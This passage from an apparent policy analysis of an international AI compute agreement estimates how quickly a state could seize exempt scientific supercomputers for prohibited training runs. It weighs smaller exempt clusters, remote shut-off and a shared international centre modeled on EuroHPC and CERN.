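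The times below assume 16-bit training at 35% utilisation, with the software ready.

| Capacity seized | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| All 111,000 in one cluster | 7 hours | 30 days |
| One of five equal national centres | 36 hours | 5 months |
| One cluster of 4,096 | 8 days | 2.2 years |

Training at 8 bits would roughly halve these times. The draft allows five days for an explanation and one day for access, and a national centre could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations before they had passed. Expelling resident inspectors would alert the other parties immediately, but they would have only a day or so to act. So the objection that exemptions become the breakout route is correct for large national machines.

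The best response is to make exempt clusters smaller. Each simulation in the climate set already uses 4,096 chips, so a limit of that size would not slow those projections. Under the same limit, one of the 96³×192 ensembles would take ten months. The B-meson lattice would take 84 years, so physicists would have to give it up or run it on a larger shared machine. The rules would also have to restrict how many exempt clusters a state may have near each other, because five joined together would be almost as large as a national centre. Remote shut-off could also help. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the US and China permanently disable each other's clusters, though a weather service might not want its forecasts to depend on relations between the two countries.

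### A shared international centre

In a shared centre, scientists from many countries would use one machine that none of their governments controlled. The closest example is EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and participating countries. It co-owns supercomputers such as JUPITER, and the EU receives computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, up to about half. Scientists submit proposals, reviewers rank them, and a large allocation typically takes several months. A shared centre for exempt work could also require applicants to declare their code, the number of chips they would use and any AI training. Staff would run the scheduler and could stop a suspicious job and close the user's account.

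At CERN, each experiment estimates its computing needs in advance, independent scientists check the estimate, and national funding agencies pledge capacity at their own sites. This way of sharing computing works for data analysis that is easy to divide among sites, but it wouldn't give anyone the single fast machine that a large lattice calculation needs.

A machine with 34,000 H100s, enough for the B-meson lattice, would cost about $330 million a year by the earlier estimate for hardware and electricity. Meeting the whole demand would cost $1.1 billion a year, roughly CERN's annual budget. Much of this would replace national spending.

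In the 1990s, American officials considering a Cray for a network of Israeli universities disagreed about whether anyone could supervise a shared machine. One opponent said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Department of Energy supported the Cray but opposed smaller machines for individual universities. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, reports that the department thought scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using an in-house computer. The department's argument is stronger for AI training, because a prohibited run on a shared cluster would occupy thousands of chips for days where an international staff could see it.

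This exemption also carries less breakout risk than any other. A state that left the agreement would lose its accounts and own none of the chips. Only the host could seize the machine, whose 34,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a day. The host should therefore be a small country with no large AI industry, and other states should be able to disable the site. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for AI infrastructure in general, in which third countries hold chips that others could confiscate or destroy if a party withdrew.

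Poorer states might still wait behind richer ones. If a shared facility allocated computing time by contribution, as EuroHPC does, they would get very little. Peer review would only partly help, because groups that have used large machines write better proposals. Reserving a share of the time for poorer states would be more reliable. A tenth of the total demand, about 11,000 H100-equivalents, would almost cover one set of climate projections a year for countries that have never been able to run their own. India's experience with the Cray suggests that a state negotiating alone would get a slower machine after a delay.

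A single site is an obvious target for sabotage or attack, and losing it would stop everyone's work. Two half-size centres in different countries would reduce that risk and lengthen a host's breakout time, but neither could handle the largest runs. Losing access for political reasons is probably a more common danger. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, although Russian scientists had worked there for decades. A government that expected similar treatment would want a machine at home, so a shared centre would need rules that keep scientific access open during disputes unrelated to AI.
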